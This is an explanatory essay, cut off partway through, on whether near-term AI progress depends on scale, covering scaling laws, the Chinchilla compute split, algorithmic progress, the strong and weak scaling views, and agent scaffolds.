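# Does near-term AI progress depend on scale, even if scale is not the only source of gains?

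## What scale means and what it is to depend on it

In artificial intelligence, scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters (adjustable numbers) that developers put into a system. The leading companies have increased all three very fast since about 2020, and their systems have become far more capable over the same period. Many people conclude that progress over the next one to three years will depend on scale, even if scale is not the only source of gains. Some of them think bigger versions of current models are nearly enough, some think scale must be combined with better algorithms, and some expect much of the gain to come from tools and software around the model. *AI scaling*, an overview page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, opens by stating that scale dominates the story of AI progress.

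Whether progress depends on scale matters to forecasters because they can't predict when the next good research idea will come, but they can see chip orders, data centres and budgets well in advance. If capability follows from those investments, forecasters can work partly from construction schedules, and have to lower their forecasts if money, power or chips run short. *Scaling*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Atlas, applies the same reasoning to safety work, arguing that if scale drives progress, people can prepare for a level of capability before it arrives.

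The phrase "depends on scale" has no fixed meaning, because one can scale several things and progress can depend on them in several ways.

### From parameters and data to a scaling law

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. N is the number of parameters. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and D is the number of tokens they train the model on. In pretraining, the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

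N and D very nearly fix C. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That gives 6N per token, and over D tokens:

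C ≈ 6ND

The count leaves out some smaller terms, such as the extra work that very long inputs cause.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using the transformer design behind nearly all current language models. Loss fell along a smooth power law in parameters (N), training data (D) and compute (C), as long as the other two were not limiting it. The shape of the network hardly mattered. When compute was allocated well, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.050), so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving it would take roughly a million times the compute.

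The usual general form of such a law is:

L = E + kC^(−a)

Here k and a are constants that researchers fit to their training runs, and E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly which word a writer will choose next. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law without an E. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put one in and kept parameters and data apart:

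L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. To recover the formula in C alone, one picks the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed budget 6ND = C. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). With these choices, both penalties shrink as C^(−a), where a = αβ/(α+β). The one-variable law therefore holds only if the developer splits the budget well, and a bad split raises the loss above the law's value.

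### The Chinchilla rule, worked through

The two papers disagree about how to split the compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that, for ten times the compute, developers make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and concluded by three methods that the two should grow about equally. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier study's use of one training schedule for all runs, which made shorter runs look worse than necessary. Many of the earlier models were also very small.

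DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test their answer, they used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, an exam-like test across 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher scored 60.0.

Chinchilla's ratio, 20 tokens for each parameter, became the rule of thumb. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C = 120N². For a budget of 10^25 FLOP:

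- N = √(10^25 / 120), or about 290 billion parameters
- D = 20N, or about 5.8 trillion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues make a similar projection of 280 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Elsewhere, the same paper gives 6.8 trillion tokens for a model of that size, which suggests how rough the rule is. With ten times the compute, N and D each rise by √10, about 3.2-fold, to about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the starting budget in this example.

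The rule has held up fairly well. A replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found a fault in one of the three original fits, and the corrected fit agrees with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the rule. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the form of the curve, the training setup and the fitting can change the conclusions significantly, and that many papers omit details needed for replication. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale. So the general shape of these curves deserves a good deal of trust, though any particular exponent deserves rather less.

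Two limits matter for forecasting. First, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users will often train a smaller model on far more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Second, the law predicts loss, but people want a model that performs tasks well, and the formula does not convert loss into task scores. On one standard text collection, Chinchilla's loss was only about 4 per cent lower than Gopher's (and some overlap between training and test text may have made Chinchilla's result look better), yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

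Comparing the two models also shows that "scale" is ambiguous. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much data, using the same amount of compute. Whether scale produced the improvement depends on which of these quantities one means, and all three describe only pretraining.

### Four places to spend compute

The scaling laws above describe pretraining. Developers also use compute for reinforcement learning, one of the steps that follow it. The model makes many attempts at a task, a checker or another model scores them, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting parameters. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute reinforcement learning takes. For OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before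 answering, Epoch AI assumed it took between 1 and 30 per cent as much compute as training the underlying model.

Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses when it runs. A developer can improve a model's answers by using more of it, without changing the parameters. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe repeated sampling as one of the simplest ways to do this. The model generates k independent solutions to a problem and succeeds if at least one is right. The success rate rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of k. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers also uses more inference compute.

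Experiments, meaning the trial runs and failed ideas behind a release, also use compute, and more of it than most outsiders would guess. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went into the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 per cent for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, over roughly the year to mid or late 2025. The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the shares of operations performed may differ from these shares of spending.

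Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Using press reports, it estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion, respectively, in 2025. Both splits are already out of date. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

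The four kinds of scale do not move together. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was likely higher than for GPT-4.5. Whether OpenAI scaled up or down for GPT-5 therefore depends on which kind of scale is meant. Growth rates also differ. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who extrapolates "scale" has to choose which of these trends to use.

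Even the meaning of C in the formula is ambiguous. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, interprets it as "logical compute", an abstract measure of the work done on the model, regardless of how efficiently real hardware and software do it. On that reading, C can rise without a matching rise in spending.

This looseness makes it hard to show that a forecast based on scale was wrong. In December 2024, when press reports claimed that scaling had hit a wall, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. Clark granted that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had, but he argued that scaling was continuing if one also counted the compute that a model uses after training. That was a reasonable description of where the compute was going, but it is too easy a defence of a forecast, because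 one can always count another use of compute. If the next model improves after a smaller pretraining run, one can credit reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning did not grow either, perhaps the model reasons for longer. And if the whole gain came from a new method, one can say that researchers needed compute to find it.

If "scale" covers all four kinds of compute, the claim that progress depends on it could be refuted almost only by a developer who kept pace with the leaders while holding every kind flat. No leading company is trying this. The claim becomes testable if the person making it specifies in advance which kind of compute they mean. For example, "The next large gains will need larger pretraining runs" could turn out false within a year or two, whereas "The next large gains will need more compute of some sort" will probably hold whatever happens, so it is of little use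 for forecasting.

### Putting better methods in units of compute

Researchers need a common unit to compare scale with other sources of progress, and most use training compute. Algorithmic progress then means any improvement in method that gets the same result with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) call one algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute.

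The compute-equivalent gain, defined by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expresses a particular improvement as a multiple of training compute. Researchers measure performance at training compute C, first without the improvement and then with it. They then estimate C′, the compute that the old method would have needed to reach the improved score. The gain is C′/C.

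Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP. A new method then matches, with the same compute, what the old method would have achieved with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its compute-equivalent gain is 3. The next year, the developer uses the new method and four times the compute. The new model is as good as one trained by the old method with 12 × 10^24 FLOP. Its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has grown twelvefold. These numbers are invented but plausible, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective compute in pretraining at over tenfold a year.

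A compute-equivalent gain is useful but easy to over-interpret, because it applies to only one benchmark and one family of models. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, training a model on examples of people following instructions improved its results on tests of following instructions as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold, but gave no gain on many other language tests. The measure also leaves out the compute needed to run the improvement. One technique in the survey, which has a second model pick the best of 100 candidate answers, had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26-fold on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. This looks like an algorithmic gain if one counts only training compute, and like scaling if one counts inference.

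Multiplying 4 by 3 to get effective compute is also valid only if the new method would give a factor of 3 at either compute budget. Some methods give larger gains at larger budgets, and for those the two factors cannot be cleanly separated.

### Three things "depends on scale" can mean

Even with the kind of compute settled, three different claims go under the same words:

1. **Sufficiency.** Scale is enough. Enlarge present kinds of model and the progress in question arrives without any important new idea.
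2. **Largest share.** Of the progress that occurs, more comes from scale than from any other source.
3. **Slowdown.** If compute stopped growing, progress would slow sharply.

The invented developer's effective compute grew by a factor of 12, with physical compute contributing a factor of 4 and method a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for factors that multiply, physical compute supplied 56 per cent of the growth, so the largest-share claim is true here. The example does not support the sufficiency claim, because the developer also used a new method and nobody knows how far the old one would have gone.

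If the developer's compute stopped growing but new methods kept arriving at the same rate, growth would drop from twelvefold to threefold a year, a bit under half the old pace in logarithmic terms. But if finding new methods takes ever larger experiments, or if they help only at ever larger budgets, the factor of 3 would shrink too and progress could come close to stopping. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that much of the past progress other studies attributed to better algorithms may itself be a consequence of growing compute. On the other hand, a developer with no prospect of more chips might put more people onto efficiency, find improvements that weren't worth pursuing before, and lose rather little. Compute's 56 per cent share of growth is consistent with either outcome.

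The largest-share claim can also fail while the slowdown claim holds. If compute doubles and methods improve sixfold, compute's share is only 28 per cent. But if researchers found those methods by running trials on a growing stock of chips, freezing the stock would still slow progress sharply.

The claim that near-term progress depends on scale, even though scale is not the only source of gains, is either the largest-share claim or the slowdown claim. It cannot be the sufficiency claim, because it concedes that gains have other sources. People still confuse the three. The AI Safety Atlas chapter lists, among the arguments for the strong scaling view (roughly, sufficiency), an estimate that 65 per cent of performance gains in language models came from more compute and data and 35 per cent from better algorithms. That estimate is evidence about shares and cannot show that the field could have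 done without the 35 per cent. The chapter later cites the same figure in support of the weaker view that progress needs better algorithms as well as scale.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. A scaling law describes how loss falls as compute grows and the method stays fixed, so it is evidence about sufficiency, but only to the extent that loss tracks ability. Accounting studies of past progress estimate the share of gains that came from scale. The slowdown claim is probably the one a forecaster most needs, but it is the hardest to test because it concerns a situation that the leading developers have not yet been in. The evidence for it has to be indirect, from experiments that hold compute fixed and from developers who had less compute.

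## The strong and weak scaling views

The strong scaling view is that scale is sufficient to reach transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who hold the weak scaling view agree that scale is the main driver of progress, but they think overcoming particular bottlenecks requires changes to the architecture or the training algorithm. Both sides usually start from an observation about the history of the field.

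### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge by a large margin. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to build in an understanding of the game, but the program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

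Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but a single research project is too short for researchers to notice. They treat their compute as fixed, so building their own knowledge into a method looks like the best way to improve results, and at first it works. Later the gains level off, and the added complexity makes the method worse at using the extra compute that has become available. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

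This is good evidence that methods that can make use of more compute tend to win. It doesn't show which of those methods to scale, and researchers still had to invent each winning method. Sutton seems unconvinced that the field has picked the right one. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, his objection is roughly that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and special training environments to learn how to use Excel, though Patel admits he may have it wrong.

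The lesson is also about what happens over decades. Sutton grants that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, which includes the next one to three years. But he was writing about compute that grows as chips get cheaper, and the leading developers have been raising training compute much faster than that, largely by spending more, so a clever workaround may now go out of date in two years instead of twenty.

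### Branwen's scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, turned this history into a forecast in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to OpenAI's newly announced language model, GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and a very similar design. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, but it could often do a new task, such as translation, arithmetic or unscrambling anagrams, after a user put a few examples into the input. Nobody had designed it to learn from examples this way. Branwen took this as a sign that abilities that seem to need specialized components can appear in a simple network once it is big enough and has enough varied data.

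His explanation starts with how programs get better at predicting text. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to specify each character. One that has learned how common each letter is needs about 5, and one that has learned vocabulary needs 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. Most of the improvement therefore comes early, from shallow regularities. The remaining errors concern things like whether a character is still alive or whether ice cream melts in a freezer, and a model can remove them only by better representing the world the text describes.

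Branwen argues that a network memorises sums at first because memorising a few is easier than learning arithmetic. With enough examples, the list of memorised sums becomes larger than a general procedure for adding, and training then favours the procedure. On this account, a small model trained on little data looks shallow because its training hasn't required it to learn general procedures.

Branwen writes that he had long found this argument unconvincing. Other algorithms are intelligent in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Training might have required more text than exists, or the model might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind, so his case rests more on an experimental result than on the theory. As far as he knew, nobody had predicted that result quantitatively.

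### The strong view in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best recent statement of the strong view in February 2026, in an interview with Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei says he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 under the name "The Big Blob of Compute", which says that clever new techniques matter very little. Seven things do matter:

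- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep improving the model as training grows
- two further items concerned with keeping the calculation numerically stable

Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal in reinforcement learning is another. Amodei reports that scores on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks also rise steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training.

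Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent, and his hunch, at about even odds, was that it would take one to three years. These are forecasts from someone who sells the product, but the hypothesis behind them is fairly specific. Despite its name, it also depends on more than scale. People have to choose the objective and assemble broad enough data, and adding reinforcement learning to language models was a large change in practice, even if Amodei can fairly say that his 2017 document already covered it. His version of the strong view allows for a good deal of engineering and denies only that the field needs a new idea.

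### Three uses of "strong" and "weak"

Writers on scaling use the same two words for different claims, and a reader who moves between them can easily go wrong. The AI Safety Atlas chapter credits its definitions to Branwen, but they differ from his. Philosophers of science have a third usage, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) set out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*

| Usage | Strong | Weak |
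|---|---|---|
| Branwen | Once a scalable architecture exists, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour | Researchers must still invent the components of intelligence one by one, though each component can then scale |
| *Scaling* (AI Safety Atlas) | Present architectures with more compute and data will reach transformative AI | Scale drives most progress, and incremental changes clear particular bottlenecks |
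| Rushing and Gomez-Lavin | New abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls | Loss falls as a power law in compute |

Branwen used "weak" for the outlook he attributed to DeepMind in 2020. He thought the company expected to rebuild a mammalian brain module by module and valued compute as a tool for finding the right algorithms. This view is much more demanding than the Atlas's weak view. Someone who thinks several major inventions are still missing holds the weak view in Branwen's sense but neither view in the Atlas's. The chapter itself uses both senses. It says the weak view needs no fundamental breakthroughs, but it cites as possible support the research plans of Sutton and Yann LeCun, who both want quite different kinds of system.

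The weak hypothesis, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define it, could be true even if larger models never learned to do anything new. They consider it testable but uninteresting. They call the strong hypothesis unfalsifiable because its proponents don't say in advance which abilities will appear at what size. Branwen's essay supports this criticism. He calculated how far the loss of a future GPT-4 might fall, but said he didn't know what the model would then be able to do.

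### The bottlenecks that weak holders name

The Atlas's milder sense of "weak" is the relevant one for forecasting the next few years, and people who hold the weak view in this sense mostly point to how models learn. For example, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls himself moderately bearish in the short term and explosively bullish in the long term. He notes that a whole supply chain of companies builds practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. This work would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, so he takes developers' spending on it as a sign that such learning isn't close.

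In the interview, Patel illustrated the problem to Amodei with the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He said a model may perform at seven out of ten on a similar task, but he can't help it improve over time as he would an employee. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it loses whatever it picks up in a conversation when that conversation ends, unless some software saves it.

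Amodei had two answers. The first was that developers don't intend to teach every skill separately, just as they never intended to show a model every possible sentence. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalise well, but GPT-2 did after learning from a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of tasks widens. The second was that a model can already learn from the text in its context, and a million tokens is as much as a person reads in days or weeks. He thought this might be enough without continual learning, though he wasn't sure. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

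*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, similarly argues that improvised memory should become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because models are getting better at keeping notes and finding details in long contexts. How useful it becomes depends largely on whether a model can work fluently with ideas it has only read in its notes, or needs to have them in its parameters. As Patel pointed out, a codebase is already a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to learn. Few other jobs leave such a record, so coding doesn't settle the question.

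In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, Branwen expected continual learning to come naturally once developers kept training models on new data as it arrived. He later added that research still strongly supports the idea but nobody uses it in practice yet. The strong view's answer to continual learning may therefore be right, but it remains largely untried at the scale where it would matter.

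Sample efficiency, the amount a learner gets out of each example, is the second bottleneck. Language models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person hears or reads. Larger models learn more from each token, but the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues limits this gain. If a model had unlimited parameters, the penalty for small model size, A/N^α, would vanish. That penalty and the data penalty, B/D^β, are about equal when compute is divided well between parameters and data, so the data penalty could double and the model would still reach the old loss. With β near 0.3, that means training on about 2^(−1/0.3), or a tenth, of the data. *Scaling Hypothesis 2*, a forum discussion, also puts the gain at one order of magnitude and compares it with a gap of three to six orders of magnitude between models and people.

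If the law holds, making present models bigger cannot give them human sample efficiency. The usual reply is that evolution has already done much of the learning by the time a person is born. Amodei suggests that pretraining lies between human evolution and human learning. He also guesses that the gap in sample efficiency probably doesn't matter. That seems right for subjects with plenty of data, but it is much less obvious for a job like the video editor's, where the relevant data is one employer's reactions over six months.

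Even Branwen has looked for a different way to train. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he proposes training very large networks at unusually high learning rates so that they drop memorised answers and settle on general ones. He calls this "a major change in deep learning scaling paradigms", but rates his confidence in the idea as "unlikely". The proposal fits the weak view well because it changes the training method but still needs enormous networks.

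Models have improved most on a third bottleneck, planning over long tasks. *Will scaling work?*, which Patel wrote in 2023, is a debate between an invented believer and an invented skeptic. The skeptic noted that GPT-4 could solve only 1.7 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real software repairs, and concluded that models trained to predict text were terrible at long tasks. By February 2026 Amodei was describing Anthropic engineers who no longer wrote any code themselves. His remaining doubt was about tasks whose results nobody can quickly check, such as planning a mission to Mars. The improvement in coding doesn't prove a pure form of either view right, because it came with reinforcement learning, which Amodei counts as more scaling and someone who holds the weak view can count as the targeted change.

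### The Scaling Paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling has worked but objects to how much compute it takes. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord notes that computer scientists often count a problem as tractable if the resources it requires grow as some fixed power, but the powers they meet are rarely above 3, and they would rarely call a problem tractable if the power were 20. He finds the same pattern in OpenAI's o1, whose scores on a mathematics competition rise in a straight line only because the chart shows compute on a logarithmic scale. He argues that better algorithms reduce the compute required by a constant factor each year but leave the steepness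 of the curve unchanged.

The million-fold figure is for halving the total loss, including the part that no model can remove. Halving only the removable part takes about 90 times the compute using the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data), or about 50 times using those from the 2024 replication of their work. These increases are large, but they are roughly what separated successive generations of GPT models (Ord puts each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about 70-fold). Scaling therefore looks hopeless if one thinks ability follows the total loss, but feasible with a lot more compute if it follows the removable part.

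The main reply is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in useful ability. Branwen argues that the last bits are the deepest. A model that understood pronouns perfectly would beat one that guessed "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the difference. GPT-3 is a stronger example than he realised. He wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss, but he appears to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural logarithms. On the fitted curve, a 70-fold rise in compute lowers the loss by only about 18 per cent. If that figure is right, the jump in ability that impressed him came with a much smaller improvement in prediction than he thought.

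Arithmetic partly explains how this can happen. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite the well-known finding that some apparently sudden abilities turn out to improve smoothly when researchers give partial credit for nearly correct answers. They present this as a criticism of the strong view, and it does weaken the idea that new abilities appear without earlier progress. But employers and customers often have no use for a nearly correct answer, so a smooth improvement in the model may still be a sudden one for them. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, similarly argues that poor returns on the compute used to answer queries matter less if one very expensive query can solve an open research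 problem that a cheap one can't.

The reply depends on several assumptions that a loss curve can't establish. The remaining errors have to be mostly failures of understanding, rather than rare facts or noise, and training has to fix the important ones before the money runs out. In the 100-step example, the errors also have to be independent, and the improvement has to apply to the steps that matter for that task. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical post from the GPT-3 period, rejected the first assumption. It forecast that loss would keep falling but that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That forecast has held up poorly, although the later models also had training that GPT-3 lacked, so larger pretraining runs can't explain all of the improvement.

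Ord concedes that real-world impact may improve much faster than the technical measures. If each generation earns enough to pay for the next, developers can continue until they run short of power, chips or data. His paradox is a strong objection to the claim that scale will be sufficient at a price anyone can pay, but it doesn't weaken the claim that progress depends on scale. If every further gain from present methods takes a large multiple of the compute, a freeze in compute would slow progress even more.

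### Whether models only recombine

The AI Safety Atlas chapter *Scaling* presents a different objection from the AI researcher François Chollet. He argues that a language model stores millions of small procedures during training, then retrieves and combines the ones that fit the question, whereas true reasoning would mean working out a new procedure from first principles. His example is the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models could solve it for shifts of 3 or 5 but failed at 13, which suggested that they had memorised particular cases instead of learning the rule. Thirteen is an odd example, however, because a shift of 13 is a common way of hiding text on the internet. Related tests found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to infer that B is A.

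The chapter replies that recombination has no known upper limit. With enough stored procedures and enough ways to combine them, a model might handle any new situation. Both sides accept that a larger store improves performance, so the remaining disagreement is about efficiency. A system that could derive procedures might reach the same abilities with far less data and compute. In this form, the objection overlaps with the one about sample efficiency and gives no reason to expect larger models to stop improving.

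Chollet also designed a test of the ability he thinks is missing. In his ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, language models that answered without reasoning at length scored about zero, and the best reasoning models scored a few per cent. By February 2026 the leading models had scored above 75 per cent.

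These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't work out unfamiliar rules. Critics can still call this recombination, but recombination that solves most of these puzzles is no longer much of a limitation. However, developers can train on similar puzzles, so a high score is weaker evidence about entirely different problems. Ord makes this criticism of recent benchmarks in general in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, arguing that reinforcement learning improves models mainly at tasks that the industry can check and cares about. The scores also don't show that pretraining scale was enough. They rose too fast for larger pretraining runs to be a likely explanation, and the models that did well reasoned at length before answering. This supports a strong view as broad as Amodei's much more than one that relies on bigger pretrained models alone.

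### What the two views predict for the next three years

*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, predicts that Google and Anthropic will take the next big step in scale in late 2026 or early 2027, and that training compute will keep growing fairly quickly until some time between 2029 and 2031. If the strong view is right, the resulting models should improve at all kinds of work, including tasks that no practice environment covers and no automatic checker can mark. Their memory should also improve through longer contexts and more training of the present kind. Amodei has made a more specific prediction than most. He gives even odds that, within one to three years of February 2026, a model will match a human video editor who has six months' experience with the same client.

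Someone who holds the weak view would expect larger models to improve mainly where developers can supply large amounts of data or checkable tasks. Performance at jobs that depend on months of private experience would lag well behind, and practice environments would remain a large business. The lag would end fairly abruptly, after somebody changed how models learn. An older or smaller model with the new method might then do better at such jobs than a larger one without it.

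These will be hard to tell apart because the companies building larger models are also working on continual learning, and both may arrive in the same release. A forecaster could check how a smaller model performed with the new learning method, or how the larger model performed without it. Developers run these comparisons for their own purposes but don't always publish them.

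## The view that tools and scaffolding drive progress

The strong and weak scaling views are both about the model itself. People who hold the tools-based view think much of the gain in what AI systems can do comes from the software that developers build around the model, called a scaffold or harness. It can include web search, code interpreters, stores of notes, programs that check answers, and arrangements in which several models share a task. The *Scaling* chapter compares a language model to a single transistor, which can do little alone, though enough of them make a supercomputer. If the comparison is right, AI systems could keep improving for some time after the models inside them stop improving.

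### From "schlep" to "unhobbling"

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed the research literature to estimate the gains from five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Most of the techniques raised the score on some benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Training Toolformer to use the tools added about 0.1 per cent to its compute. Toolformer did not improve at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

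Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, whose benchmarks may overstate the gains, and they don't put much weight on any single estimate. They also express each gain as the increase in training compute that would match it, which isn't possible for some of the most striking cases. In one system, GPT-4 planned chemical syntheses and ran them on laboratory hardware, which no model could do without tools, however much compute was used to train it.

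Ajeya Cotra called this kind of work "schlep" in *Scale, schlep, and systems* (2023), a Planned Obsolescence blog post that Kelsey Piper helped draft. Schlep turns a language model into a useful product through better prompts, fact-checking steps, plug-ins and a lot of ordinary software engineering. Her example is ChatGPT, which used much the same technology as the earlier InstructGPT but reached 100 million users within two months, mostly because it was easier to use. She thought schlep alone could make systems built on GPT-4-level models much more useful within five years, but she also called scale by far the biggest factor in progress up to then.

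Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the word "unhobbling" in 2024. He thinks models have abilities that they can't use by default, and that simple changes can unlock them. The abstract of his talk that year (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024) lists three drivers of progress. Two are compute and algorithmic efficiency, which it says each grow about threefold a year. The third is unhobbling, which turns a chatbot into an agent, and the abstract gives no rate for it. Unhobbling is broader than scaffolding because it includes training on human feedback, which changes the model's parameters.

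Cotra and Aschenbrenner make claims about how large a share of the gains comes from outside the model, but neither thinks tools can replace scale. Researchers can test these claims by changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed.

### How an agent scaffold works

A language model receives text and returns text. It can't open a file or run a program, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless someone sends it again. An agent scaffold is an ordinary program that fills both gaps. The simplest common design, ReAct, is a loop:

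1. The program sends the model the task, with a list of tools and the format for requesting them.
2. The model returns some reasoning and a request, for example to run a test on a piece of code.
3. The program runs the test and adds the result to the text so far.
4. The program sends the longer text back, and the model requests its next action.
5. The loop stops when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens.

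Other scaffolds call the model many times for each action. In Triframe, which METR (2026) uses to test AI agents, one call suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. LATS, an agent in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, tries several continuations, uses test results and the model's own judgement to estimate how promising each one is, and goes back to the better ones.

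The scaffold also controls memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a long task soon produces more than that. The scaffold can delete the oldest text (truncation) or have the model write a summary and continue from there (compaction). It can also save notes to a file. These settings matter because the model may need a fact at step 200 that was dropped at step 50.

### ARC-AGI-3 with one model and two harnesses

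The largest published effect of this kind comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC grid puzzles. The model gets a small game with no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people need.

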